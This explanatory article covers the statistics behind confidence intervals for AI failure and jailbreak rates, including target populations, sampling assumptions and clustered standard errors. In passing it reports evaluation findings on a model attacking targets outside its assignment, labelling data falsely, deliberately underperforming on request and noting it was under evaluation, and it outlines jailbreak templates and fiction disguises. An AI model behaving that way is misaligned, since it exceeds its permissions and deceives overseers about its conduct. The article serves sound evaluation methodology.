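# Statistical assumptions behind confidence intervals for AI failure and jailbreak rates

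## What a failure rate and its confidence interval claim

AI developers and outside testing organisations publish figures for how often a system misbehaves. A failure rate is the share of tests in which a system does something the evaluator counts as a failure, such as explaining how to build a weapon or deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. Many of these tests use jailbreaks, prompts or procedures meant to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The usual figure for a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the jailbreak as a success, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Developers often report the complementary figure, the refusal rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak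 tests, leaving 8.5% that it did not refuse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

Some reports add a confidence interval, a range around the rate meant to show how far chance could have moved it. The interval is valid only if the evaluator obtained the data in a certain way, which readers can't tell from the numbers alone.

### From prompts to a percentage

To measure a failure rate, an evaluator collects prompts and runs the system on them. Each run on one prompt or scenario is an attempt. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, labels each response as a failure or not. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts.

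Each of these steps involves choices that affect the result. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write attack prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms that would break past GPT models, and it reports the proportion of attacks that each tested model refused. It ran the test without the product's classifiers, so the result describes the model alone. A second jailbreak test in the same section uses a different counting rule. The attacker gets up to *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model's score on that test will therefore fall as *n* grows, even if its behaviour stays the same.

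A model can also refuse a prompt on one run and fail on the same prompt on another. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes this variability to hardware, the evaluation procedure, randomness in the test environment and the random sampling models use to choose words. It criticizes evaluators for often treating models as if they gave one fixed answer.

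### Twelve failures in 200 prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts once each, and the judge labels 12 of the responses as failures. The observed rate is 12/200, or 6%.

Most readers want to know the rate over all prompts of that sort, not just those 200. This true rate is the target quantity (statisticians say "estimand"), and the 6% is an estimate of it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions as if they were drawn from a much larger unseen set, a "question universe", and takes the average over that set as the quantity of interest.

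The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, under an assumed way of drawing the data. Here it follows from a short argument. Score each prompt 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent scores has that variance divided by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result. Nobody knows *p*, so the evaluator puts the observed 0.06 in its place:

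standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the averages of many independent results scatter around the true value in roughly a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. So the evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, about 3.3 points, from the observed rate and reports a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.3%. With the same failure rate in four times as many prompts, 48 failures in 800, the interval would be half as wide, from 4.4% to 7.6%.

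The 95% is a property of the method used to compute the interval. If the true rate is 6% and evaluators repeatedly draw 200 new prompts, computing an interval this way each time, the number of failures will vary from draw to draw. Any count from 7 to 20 gives an interval that contains 6%, and for 200 independent tests the chance of a count in that range is 94.9%. Statisticians call this the method's coverage, meaning how often its intervals contain the target quantity over repeated draws. In about four draws out of 100, the evaluator sees six or fewer failures and reports an interval entirely below the true rate, which makes the system look safer than it is. In about one draw out of 100, the interval is entirely above the true rate.

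The 95% is not the probability that this interval, 2.7% to 9.3%, contains the true rate. A second team could draw its own 200 prompts from the same population and find 29 failures, which would give an interval of 9.6% to 19.4%. Such a pair of intervals is unlikely but possible. Because they don't overlap, they cannot each have a 95% chance of containing the same number. To attach a probability to one particular interval, an analyst must also specify which rates were plausible before the test. The result is a Bayesian credible interval.

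Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, acknowledges this distinction in a footnote but calls it pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions. He has a point about the numbers, since the two kinds of interval are typically nearly the same for large datasets. But the long-run reading refers to repeated draws from one population by one procedure, which the loose reading hides. For many sets of test prompts, nobody drew even one sample this way.

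### The premises of the calculation

The formula has two inputs, 12 and 200. If an employee writes 200 prompts in an afternoon, and a random-number generator picks another 200 from a year of user traffic, 12 failures give the same interval in both cases. Whatever separates the two cases sits in the premises:

1. There is a defined population. Somebody can say which prompts the 6% is about: all the requests that users send to the product, perhaps, or all the attacks that a particular attacker model would write.
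2. Chance picked the 200 prompts out of that population, with the same probability for every prompt in it.
3. The results are independent. Given the overall rate, a failure on one prompt is no clue to the result on the next. Near-copies of one request break this premise, and Anthropic found that standard errors which allow for such groups can be more than three times the naive ones.
4. The evaluator counts attempts in a way that fits the question. One run per prompt answers a question about a single try. An attacker with more patience faces other odds: according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attacks on an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred.
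5. The labels are correct. The 12 is a count of verdicts. A judge that overlooks real failures, or flags harmless answers, shifts the whole interval and leaves no sign of having done so.
6. The formula is accurate at this sample size. It does well enough with 12 in 200, but for 2 failures in 500 the same arithmetic puts the lower limit below zero, and statisticians have better formulas for such counts.

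An analyst can check the formula's accuracy by simulation, without seeing the prompts. But both the analyst and the reader of the report need to know how the evaluator produced the data to tell whether the prompts were chosen at random and whether the judge was right.

### Which published rates carry an interval

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a much longer system card and a short page of headline claims, *Safety overview* (2026). On the short page, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that it received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI gives no interval for either claim there. "Significantly" has a technical meaning in statistics, but the page mentions no test, so the word can only have its everyday sense.

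A selection of tests by OpenAI and its outside evaluators shows that practice in the system card varies from one result to the next.

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Uncertainty given with it |
|---|---|
| Refusals of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 95% interval in brackets; no method named beside the table |
| Deliberate underperformance on request, 400 questions with three samples each | 95% Wilson interval |
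| Deliberate underperformance on request, 50 coding tasks with three samples each | 95% Wilson interval |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning, 30.9 minutes | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Lower score on image-and-text requests about hate | "not statistically significant"; no test named |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces, 3.4% | None in the table |
| Attacks on outside targets in a simulated cyber test, 60 of 499 runs | None beside the count |
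| False data labels in a simulated research task, 17 of 10,000 runs | None beside the count |
| Higher-severity flags in simulated coding work, 34 in 54,218 tasks | None beside the count |

A Wilson interval is one of the better formulas for small counts. To get a bootstrap interval, an analyst draws thousands of new samples from the observed data and calculates the interval from their spread. Both are reasonable choices, and many developers don't name their method at all. However, in the captions for the two Wilson intervals, OpenAI mentions three samples per question but doesn't state whether the formula treats them as independent results, which affects the width of the intervals.

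A missing interval matters less when a report gives the counts, because readers can calculate the interval themselves. In a cyber test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. That is a rate of 12.0%, and the formula above gives an interval of 9.2% to 14.9%. Readers can't do the same for the 3.4% rate in simulated workplaces, because OpenAI does not give the number of tasks next to the table. Several entries in that table are 0.0%, which would be much stronger evidence of a low failure rate after 5,000 tasks than after 50.

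A narrow interval doesn't guarantee much either. The false data labels come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It ran one simulated research task 10,000 times without the warnings about harm that it added in control runs. Seventeen runs failed, which gives a narrow interval of about 0.09% to 0.25% by the simple formula. But Apollo found that Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was under evaluation, and the testing window was short. For these reasons, Apollo believes that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

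Even for the bracketed 95% jailbreak intervals, OpenAI does not say beside the table whether the population is everything these attackers might have written or some broader class of attacks. It does rule out real production traffic, warning that its older models' scores on these prompts do not represent their performance there. That warning is fair, since the attackers had instructions to beat older models.

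A "±" given without a definition could mean a 95% margin of error or one standard error. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that violate its usage policy. If 0.29 is a 95% margin, the interval for the rate of responses that were not harmless is about 0.95% to 1.53%. If it is one standard error, the 95% interval is about 0.67% to 1.81%, nearly twice as wide. A reader has to find out which it is before comparing the figure with anyone else's.

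Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks that when AI developers plot error bars at all, they mostly plot one standard error, often without a clear label. Those bars have about 68% coverage, but he argues that viewers take them for near certainty. The only report he had seen with properly labelled 95% intervals as error bars was by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His view is an impression from about a month of charts he saw on social media, mainly about capabilities rather than safety. OpenAI's labelled intervals for Astra are another exception to the pattern he describes.

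In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts use a common questionnaire to review 445 papers that introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. They selected the papers from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% of the 445, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

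The 16.0% comes from a sample made up mostly of benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning or coding. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks measure alignment, and the sample leaves out anything companies released without peer review, including system cards. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement over the whole questionnaire was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the 16.0% is less exact than its decimal place suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, notes that the same number does not show that the differences in the other papers are all noise, only that many of those papers lack the analysis a strong claim would need. The 16.0% also counts papers that did some statistics, whether or not the assumptions behind those statistics held.

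## The population that the rate describes

A percentage alone doesn't identify the population it describes. Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 100 harmful prompts, ten times each. The model never fails on 90 of the prompts and fails 60% of the time on the other 10. The evaluator counts 60 failures in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 6%.

That 6% could be an estimate of at least three target quantities:

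- The rate on these exact prompts, meaning how often the model would fail if someone ran the same 100 prompts over and over.
- The rate on similar prompts, meaning how often it would fail across some wider class to which the 100 belong, such as all the requests for help with fraud that a criminal might write.
- The rate in deployment, meaning how often it will fail on the harmful requests that reach it once people use the product.

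These rates can differ widely even when none of the difference is due to chance. Suppose the 10 troublesome prompts are all requests disguised as fiction, and the model fails 60% of the time on any request in that disguise and never on anything else. The rate on the 100 test prompts is then 6%. The deployment rate is 0.6% if 1% of the harmful requests in deployment use the disguise, but 30% if the trick becomes widely known and half of them use it.

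### Stating the target

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two of these quantities formal names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The definitions cover correct answers, but the distinction applies equally to failures.

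The width of the interval depends on the target. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares intervals for several language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals based on the usual standard error were valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the broader class of questions, but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

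Sometimes only the fixed set matters, as when a developer who has patched a model against 100 known attacks wants to know whether those 100 still work. Most published rates have to support claims about more than the items tested. *Validity*, a textbook chapter hosted at Stanford University, observes that people almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark and report the score because they expect it to generalize.

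"Similar" is a vague word for the class they generalize to. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask for a more exact statement, which they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- A success criterion, *s*, which settles for every response whether it counts as undesirable behaviour. It is the verdict of an ideal judge, and the judge in the actual test only approximates it.
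- A goal distribution, *D*, which gives the probability of each harmful request among the requests of interest.
- Attack conditions, *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model itself or only on a different one.

Once an evaluator has fixed all three and a rule for counting attempts, the attack success probability has a definite true value, which the observed ASR estimates. Changing any of these can change the true value. For example, the same jailbreak on the same model will usually have a different success probability if *D* weights all topics equally than if it weights them by how often people ask about them.

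Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of the people in the trial. A claim about future patients is an inference, which requires specifying the population they come from. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and cost. The same distinctions apply when one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%.

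Stating *D* doesn't guarantee that the test prompts are a sample from it. Some may not even belong to it. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. But when *D* is stated, outsiders can at least check the prompts against it.

### Miller's super-population

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic defines the "question universe" from the company's 2024 post more formally. Miller assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions".

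This supposition justifies the standard error from the previous section and lets an evaluator plan how many questions a test needs. For example, under some illustrative assumptions, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models.

It also lets an evaluator split the uncertainty into two parts. Miller writes the score on prompt *i* as

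*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the model's average score on that prompt, which for failures is its chance of failing there, and *εᵢ* is the luck of a particular attempt. The variance of *εᵢ* is *σᵢ*². With *n* prompts and *K* attempts on each, the variance of the overall rate is

(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n*

Var(*x*) measures how much prompts differ in their chance of failure. It is included because a different draw of prompts would have contained more or fewer prompts likely to cause failures. E[*σ*²] is the average variance of a single attempt on a given prompt, and repeating the attempts on each prompt shrinks its contribution.

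In the example, a tenth of the prompts have a failure chance of 0.6 and the rest have a chance of zero. The calculation goes as follows:

Var(*x*) = 0.1 × 0.6² − 0.06² = 0.0324

E[*σ*²] = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 0.0024 after dividing by ten attempts

For the rate on these exact prompts, only the luck of the attempts matters, because nobody is drawing new prompts. For the super-population, both terms count. An evaluator might also make the mistake of pooling all 1,000 attempts as if they were independent results. The three calculations give these margins at the 95% level:

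| Calculation | Standard error | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 prompts | √(0.0024/100) = 0.0049 | 1.0 point | 5.0% to 7.0% |
| Super-population | √((0.0324 + 0.0024)/100) = 0.0187 | 3.7 points | 2.3% to 9.7% |
| All attempts pooled | √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000) = 0.0075 | 1.5 points | 4.5% to 7.5% |

The pooled margin of 1.5 points is wrong for both targets. It is too wide for the 100 prompts, where intervals of that width would contain the true rate about 99.7% of the time. It is far too narrow for the super-population. If evaluators repeatedly drew 100 new prompts, ran each ten times and pooled the results, their "95%" intervals would contain the super-population rate only about 57% of the time. Miller warns against this calculation because ten answers to one question are not ten independent draws. The 1.5-point margin would be correct for 1,000 different prompts with one attempt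 each.

More attempts per prompt can narrow the super-population margin only so far, because they leave Var(*x*) unchanged. In the example, the margin is 4.7 points with a single attempt per prompt and 3.7 after 900 further attempts, and no number of attempts can bring it below 3.5. To narrow it further, the evaluator needs more prompts. With a single attempt per prompt, the evaluator can estimate only the sum of the two sources of variance, not each one separately.

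This arithmetic is correct if the 100 prompts are a random sample from the super-population. In most tests nobody drew such a sample, and in many it would be hard to say what the super-population contains.

### Berk and Freedman's objection

*Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) examines how researchers studying crime and punishment put error bars on their estimates, as researchers now do with jailbreak rates. In one example, a researcher has data on the women living in one shelter for victims of spouse abuse and wants to report the share seeking restraining orders. The residents are a convenience sample, meaning that the researcher uses their data because they are available. Berk and Freedman describe three ways to treat the uncertainty in that share.

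The researcher can treat the data as the whole population. The share then describes these women, which may be exactly what the shelter needs to plan its legal help. It has no sampling error, but the researcher can't use it to draw conclusions about women elsewhere or next year.

The researcher can instead name a real population, such as the residents of all shelters in the area over the past year, and treat the women in the data as a random sample of it, although no random sampling took place. Berk and Freedman point out that this requires strong assumptions. Violence in families rises around Christmas, shelters differ in whom they admit, and staff who have had trouble with one resident may turn away similar women later. If some women were more likely than others to enter the data, the estimate is biased unless the researcher knows those probabilities and can correct for them. The standard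 error does not include this bias.

Finally, the researcher can imagine both the population and the sampling. The population is then all the residents that the same social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman consider this definition circular, because all anyone knows about the population is that the data are supposed to be a random sample from it. They conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". A researcher who proceeds anyway should explain which processes generated the data and why they would produce the equivalent of a random sample.

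AI evaluators who treat their prompts as the whole population are in a better position than the shelter researcher. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a real chance mechanism creates uncertainty even when the prompts are fixed. The 1.0-point margin therefore requires only independent runs and a model whose settings stay the same, with no need for an imaginary population.

A set of 100 hand-written prompts isn't a random sample of last month's user requests, even if a log of those requests exists, because the evaluator didn't draw the prompts from it. Prompts written by red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, may also resemble one another, since somebody who finds an attack that works is likely to try more of the same kind.

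Miller's premise is an example of the double fiction, which Miller openly acknowledges with the word "hypothetical". The definition of generalized accuracy has a similar weakness. It starts from the benchmark's questions and extends to similar ones, so the sample defines the population. To its credit, NIST urges evaluators to disclose such assumptions, which lets readers see them but doesn't make them true.

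The objection is weaker when a program writes the prompts. Suppose an attacker model generates attacks at random from fixed instructions, and the evaluator keeps all of them or selects some at random. Anyone with the program can generate more, so the population is as real as the possible results of rolling a die. But the interval applies only to attacks this model would write under these instructions, which excludes those of a human criminal with a different approach.

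Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, are slightly more tolerant of super-populations than Berk and Freedman. They accept that the idea can make sense for a fairly stable system whose regularities last longer than the period the data cover. But they strictly limit inference from convenience samples. If a researcher surveys the 100 students who happen to be in a classroom and assumes a random process behind the answers, the inference applies only to the process at work in those 100 students, not to students in general. Similarly, the 1.0-point margin for 100 convenient prompts supports a claim about only those 100 prompts.

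### What a margin for fixed prompts leaves out

Limiting the claim to the fixed prompts has a drawback that psychologists know well. In experiments on language, researchers used to test people on a list of words, account for variation among the people but not among the words, and then draw conclusions about language in general. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often the usual tests find an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, two of the tests did so at least ten times as often as they should. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the same omission in brain imaging, where the standard analysis ignores variation among the pictures or sounds used.

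Tal Yarkoni extends this criticism to all of psychology in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat their subjects as a "random effect", meaning they regard the people tested as a sample from a larger group and include the variation among them in the uncertainty. They rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalize over those too.

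One of the reviewers, Daniel Lakens, objected that psychologists start from a theory and test its predictions rather than generalizing from their stimuli. Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, answers that a confirmed prediction can't prove a theory by deduction, because other explanations could account for the same result. Researchers who claim support for their theory are therefore generalizing. A developer who presents a 6% failure rate as evidence about a model's safety is also generalizing.

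The example supports Yarkoni's claim about the direction of the error. If the evaluator drew the prompts at random, an interval computed for the fixed prompts would contain the super-population rate only about 39% of the time. Quoting a margin of 1.0 point for a claim about new prompts is therefore overconfident.

The 3.7-point margin is not necessarily right, because treating prompts as a random effect assumes that they are a random sample of a larger class, which is the assumption in dispute. Berk and Freedman discuss random effects in meta-analysis, where researchers combine many studies into one estimate, and they find the method "at a considerable distance from the facts" when the studies are a convenience sample. Both sides reject the narrow interval as a statement about new prompts, but they disagree on whether a calculation can replace it when nobody drew the prompts at random.

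### Whether the interval is a minimum

A defender of the super-population can make the weaker claim that the true uncertainty is at least 3.7 points. The argument is that even a perfect random sample of 100 prompts would leave that much chance error, and a convenience sample can hardly be better.

This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it helps prevent overstated claims. If one model fails 6% of the time and another 4%, each on its own set of 100 prompts, the margin of error of 3.7 points on the first rate alone is a good reason not to call the second model safer.

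That claim is not strictly true, because some ways of choosing prompts produce less chance error than simple random sampling. In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the population into groups and draws a set number from each. Hirschauer and colleagues show that the correct standard error is then smaller than the simple formula gives, especially when the groups differ sharply from one another and the members of each group are alike. Suppose the evaluator in the example knew that a tenth of the wider class was disguised as fiction, and drew 10 fiction prompts and 90 others. Chance would no longer affect how many fiction prompts entered the test, so the correct margin for the wider class would be 1.0 point, not 3.7. Evaluators often fill quotas like this. The set with the dating-app question, for example, has ten prompts in each of 16 categories. Berk and Freedman note that the usual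 standard errors are also too large when one result makes the opposite result more likely next time.

A footnote calling the interval a minimum also wouldn't tell readers how much larger the error could be. In the scenario where half of the harmful requests in deployment use the fictional disguise, the true rate is 30%, far above the interval of 2.3% to 9.7%. A reader could easily take 9.7% as the worst case, because it is the upper end of the interval, and would be badly wrong.

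### Existing requests and future ones

Random sampling from real traffic would solve much of this. A company could number every request in last month's log, pick 1,000 at random, and run the model on those. Both the population and the sampling would be real. But the resulting failure rate would describe last month's requests, and the people who read it mostly want to know how the model will do on next month's.

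In 1975, the statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished enumerative studies, which describe a population that already exists, from analytic studies, which predict what a process will produce in the future. Estimating a model's failure rate on last month's logged requests is an enumerative problem, and random sampling from the log can solve it. Predicting the failure rate for next month is an analytic problem, because next month's requests don't exist yet and nobody can sample them. Gerald Hahn and William Meeker, who developed Deming's point in 1993, wrote that an analytic study must also assume that the future process will be statistically identical to the one that produced the sample, and that often nobody can verify this assumption.

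For jailbreaks, there are obvious reasons to doubt that future requests will resemble past ones. Attackers look for whatever works and can pass it on, so the share of disguised requests could go from 1% to half. The developer may add a filter or release the product to a new group of users. Before launch, the new model has no log, and an old model's log contains only what people asked that model. If the old model refused a certain kind of request, some users will have stopped making it, and they may try again with the new one.

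Hirschauer and colleagues ask researchers who assume a stable process to state how long they expect it to stay stable, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the assumption is plausible. A larger sample doesn't remove the need for that judgment. If a company tested every request in last month's log, there would be no error from sampling requests, but next month's rate would still depend on what people typed.

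## Independence between prompts

Calculating the standard error for 12 failures in 200 prompts assumes that each prompt provides separate evidence. If the prompts are 20 requests with ten wordings each, they provide less evidence than 200 separate requests would, and the interval is too narrow. Jailbreak tests often contain this kind of repetition. Evaluators can correct for it if they know which prompts are related, but they can only partly determine this from the text of the prompts.

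### What independence requires

Two results are independent if the chance that both are failures equals the product of their separate chances of failure. If two prompts each fail 6% of the time, both fail 0.36% of the time when the results are independent, but 6% of the time when the prompts are rewordings that always get the same verdict. The results of a whole test are independent if the product rule holds for every combination of results on any number of its prompts.

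Results with equal chances of failure are identically distributed, but they aren't necessarily independent. The two rewordings have equal chances of failure, yet their results are completely dependent. Runs on 100 fixed prompts can be independent even if ten of the prompts fail 60% of the time and the rest never do.

Results are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer patched a model before the test, and the failure rate is 2% with the patch and 10% without it. An outsider who doesn't know whether the model was patched should give every prompt a 6% chance of failing, whatever the order of the prompts. But one failure makes it more likely that the patch is missing, which raises the chance of failure on the next prompt to 8.7%, so the results are exchangeable but not independent. They become independent once the outsider knows which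 rate applies, which is why the premise behind the simple formula must include the condition "given the overall rate".

For two pass/fail results, zero correlation is equivalent to independence. With three or more, every pair can be uncorrelated while the whole set is dependent. For example, prompts A and B might each fail independently with probability 1/2, while C fails only when exactly one of A and B does. Knowing one result doesn't help predict another, but knowing any two determines the third. The usual standard error formula requires only that each pair be uncorrelated, because the variance of an average depends only on the individual variances and the pairwise correlations. The interval's 95% coverage also requires the average to be approximately normally distributed, which uncorrelated pairs don't guarantee.

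Near-copies in a test don't always break independence. Berk and Freedman define random sampling as drawing each unit independently, with an equal chance for every unit at each draw. If an evaluator samples a traffic log this way and thousands of users have pasted in the same jailbreak, the sample will contain many copies of it. The simple formula is still correct for that log because each copy was drawn independently. The formula fails when someone thinks of an attack and adds ten versions of it to the test, because the versions are selected together and a new draw would replace them all with versions of a different attack. If the claim is only about the prompts in the test, near-copies do no harm because no new prompts would be drawn.

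### Where the repetition comes from

Many jailbreak prompts consist of a harmful request inside a template, a reusable wrapper such as a role-play. HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks, includes human-written jailbreaks of this kind. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 1,212 of these prompts, which combine 300 requests with 91 templates. The average template appears in about 13 prompts and the average request in about four, so each prompt belongs to two groups, one that shares its template and one that shares its request.

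Other prompt sets grow by paraphrase and translation. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started from 200 HarmBench requests. They had a language model replace the harmful words in each request with blanks, translate and reword the result, and fill the blanks in several ways. This produced roughly 870 harmful variants of each request across 60 languages.

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, is repetitive because of how its creators made it. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), they wrote 50 instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and asked for ten more. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the 520 instructions contain the word "bomb", compared with 7 of 783 in another set.

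Counting a word is only a rough way to count duplicates, since two instructions about bombs may ask for different things. But other researchers evidently found duplicates too. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) follows earlier work in removing them and testing on 50 representative requests. *JailbreakBench* (2024) takes 18% of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and ensures that every request is unique, "in contrast to several existing datasets".

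### Clustered standard errors

A cluster is a group of prompts whose results tend to go together. If the evaluator knows the clusters, a formula that Miller borrows from the social sciences corrects the standard error:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

SE is the simple standard error and *s̄* is the overall failure rate. The sum runs over all pairs of different prompts in the same cluster and counts each pair in both orders. If the failure rate is 6%, a failure lies 0.94 above the average and a pass lies 0.06 below it. Each time a pair is counted, two failures add 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88 to the sum, while a failure and a pass subtract 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.06. If results within clusters are unrelated, these products tend to cancel, which leaves the simple standard error.

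Suppose 200 prompts form 20 clusters of ten and there are 12 failures. If one cluster has six failures, another has three and three more have one each, the clustered standard error is 3.2 points and the margin is 6.3 points, nearly twice the 3.3 points from the simple formula. If all 12 failures are in different clusters, the margin is only about 2 points, because the failures are spread more evenly than would usually happen by chance.

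Miller compared the two standard errors on three tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
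| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The correction can range from trivial to threefold, but all three tests measure capability, so the ratios don't show how large it would be for jailbreaks.

Some safety researchers already allow for clusters. *MemForm* (2026), a test of attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, bases several questions on each case and computes its bootstrap intervals by resampling whole cases instead of single questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether examples of harmful advice in a prompt lead a model to misbehave on other topics. On 35 questions, the misbehaviour rate was 28.6% when the examples were financial advice presented as demonstrations, and 1.1% when the material was presented as documents. The researchers then sorted the questions into 16 families, because some resembled one another, and gave each family equal weight.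 The gap was almost unchanged at 27.9 points, and its interval still excluded zero.

The formula assumes that clusters are independent, so it doesn't correct for the dependence between clusters that one red-teamer wrote with the same idea in mind. It also requires each prompt to be in a single cluster. For the HarmBench jailbreaks, clustering by template misses the dependence between prompts that share a request. An evaluator would need a two-way version of the formula to account for shared templates and shared requests.

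Clustered standard errors also require enough clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that they tend to be too small when clusters are few, and that test problems for language models often come from only two to ten sources. In the extreme case, all 200 prompts in a test are variants of one attack. The deviations from the average then add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error close to zero even though the evaluator has tried only one idea. Statistical corrections for small numbers of clusters still rely on the clusters in the sample.

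### The design effect

Readers of a published failure rate seldom have the individual results that the clustered formula needs. A simpler correction uses only the size of the clusters and how strongly results within them agree. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 defined the design effect as the actual variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. For clusters of equal size,

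design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of prompts in a cluster and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

The formula follows from adding up variances and covariances. If each result has variance *v*, the sum of *n* independent results has variance *nv*. In clusters of size *m*, each result also has a covariance of *rv* with each of the other *m* − 1 results in its cluster. The variance of the sum is then *nv* + *n*(*m* − 1)*rv*, which is *nv* multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

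For 200 prompts in 20 clusters of ten with *r* = 0.3:

design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

effective sample size = 200 / 3.7 ≈ 54

standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 54) ≈ 0.032

The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give the same precision. For these 200 prompts it is 54, so the margin of error on a 6% failure rate grows from 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points. An evaluator who ignored the clusters and used the 3.3-point margin would produce "95%" intervals that contain the target only about 69% of the time.

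The corrected interval runs from −0.3% to 12.3%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The design effect corrects the variance but not the shape of the distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to red-team prompts built from templates, and calls it a first-order heuristic when an analyst uses the effective sample size in a formula for independent pass/fail results.

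Adding more rewordings of the same 20 requests would hardly help. With *r* = 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many rewordings the evaluator writes. Adding one more rewording of each request would raise it from 54 to only 55, while adding 20 new, unrelated requests would raise it to about 64.

Very unequal cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* accepts the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation for *m*, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose the 200 prompts consist of one group of 105 and 19 groups of five. The average size is still ten, but most prompts share a group with 104 others. With *r* = 0.3, the design effect is about 18 and the effective sample size is 11, compared with the 54 calculated from the average size.

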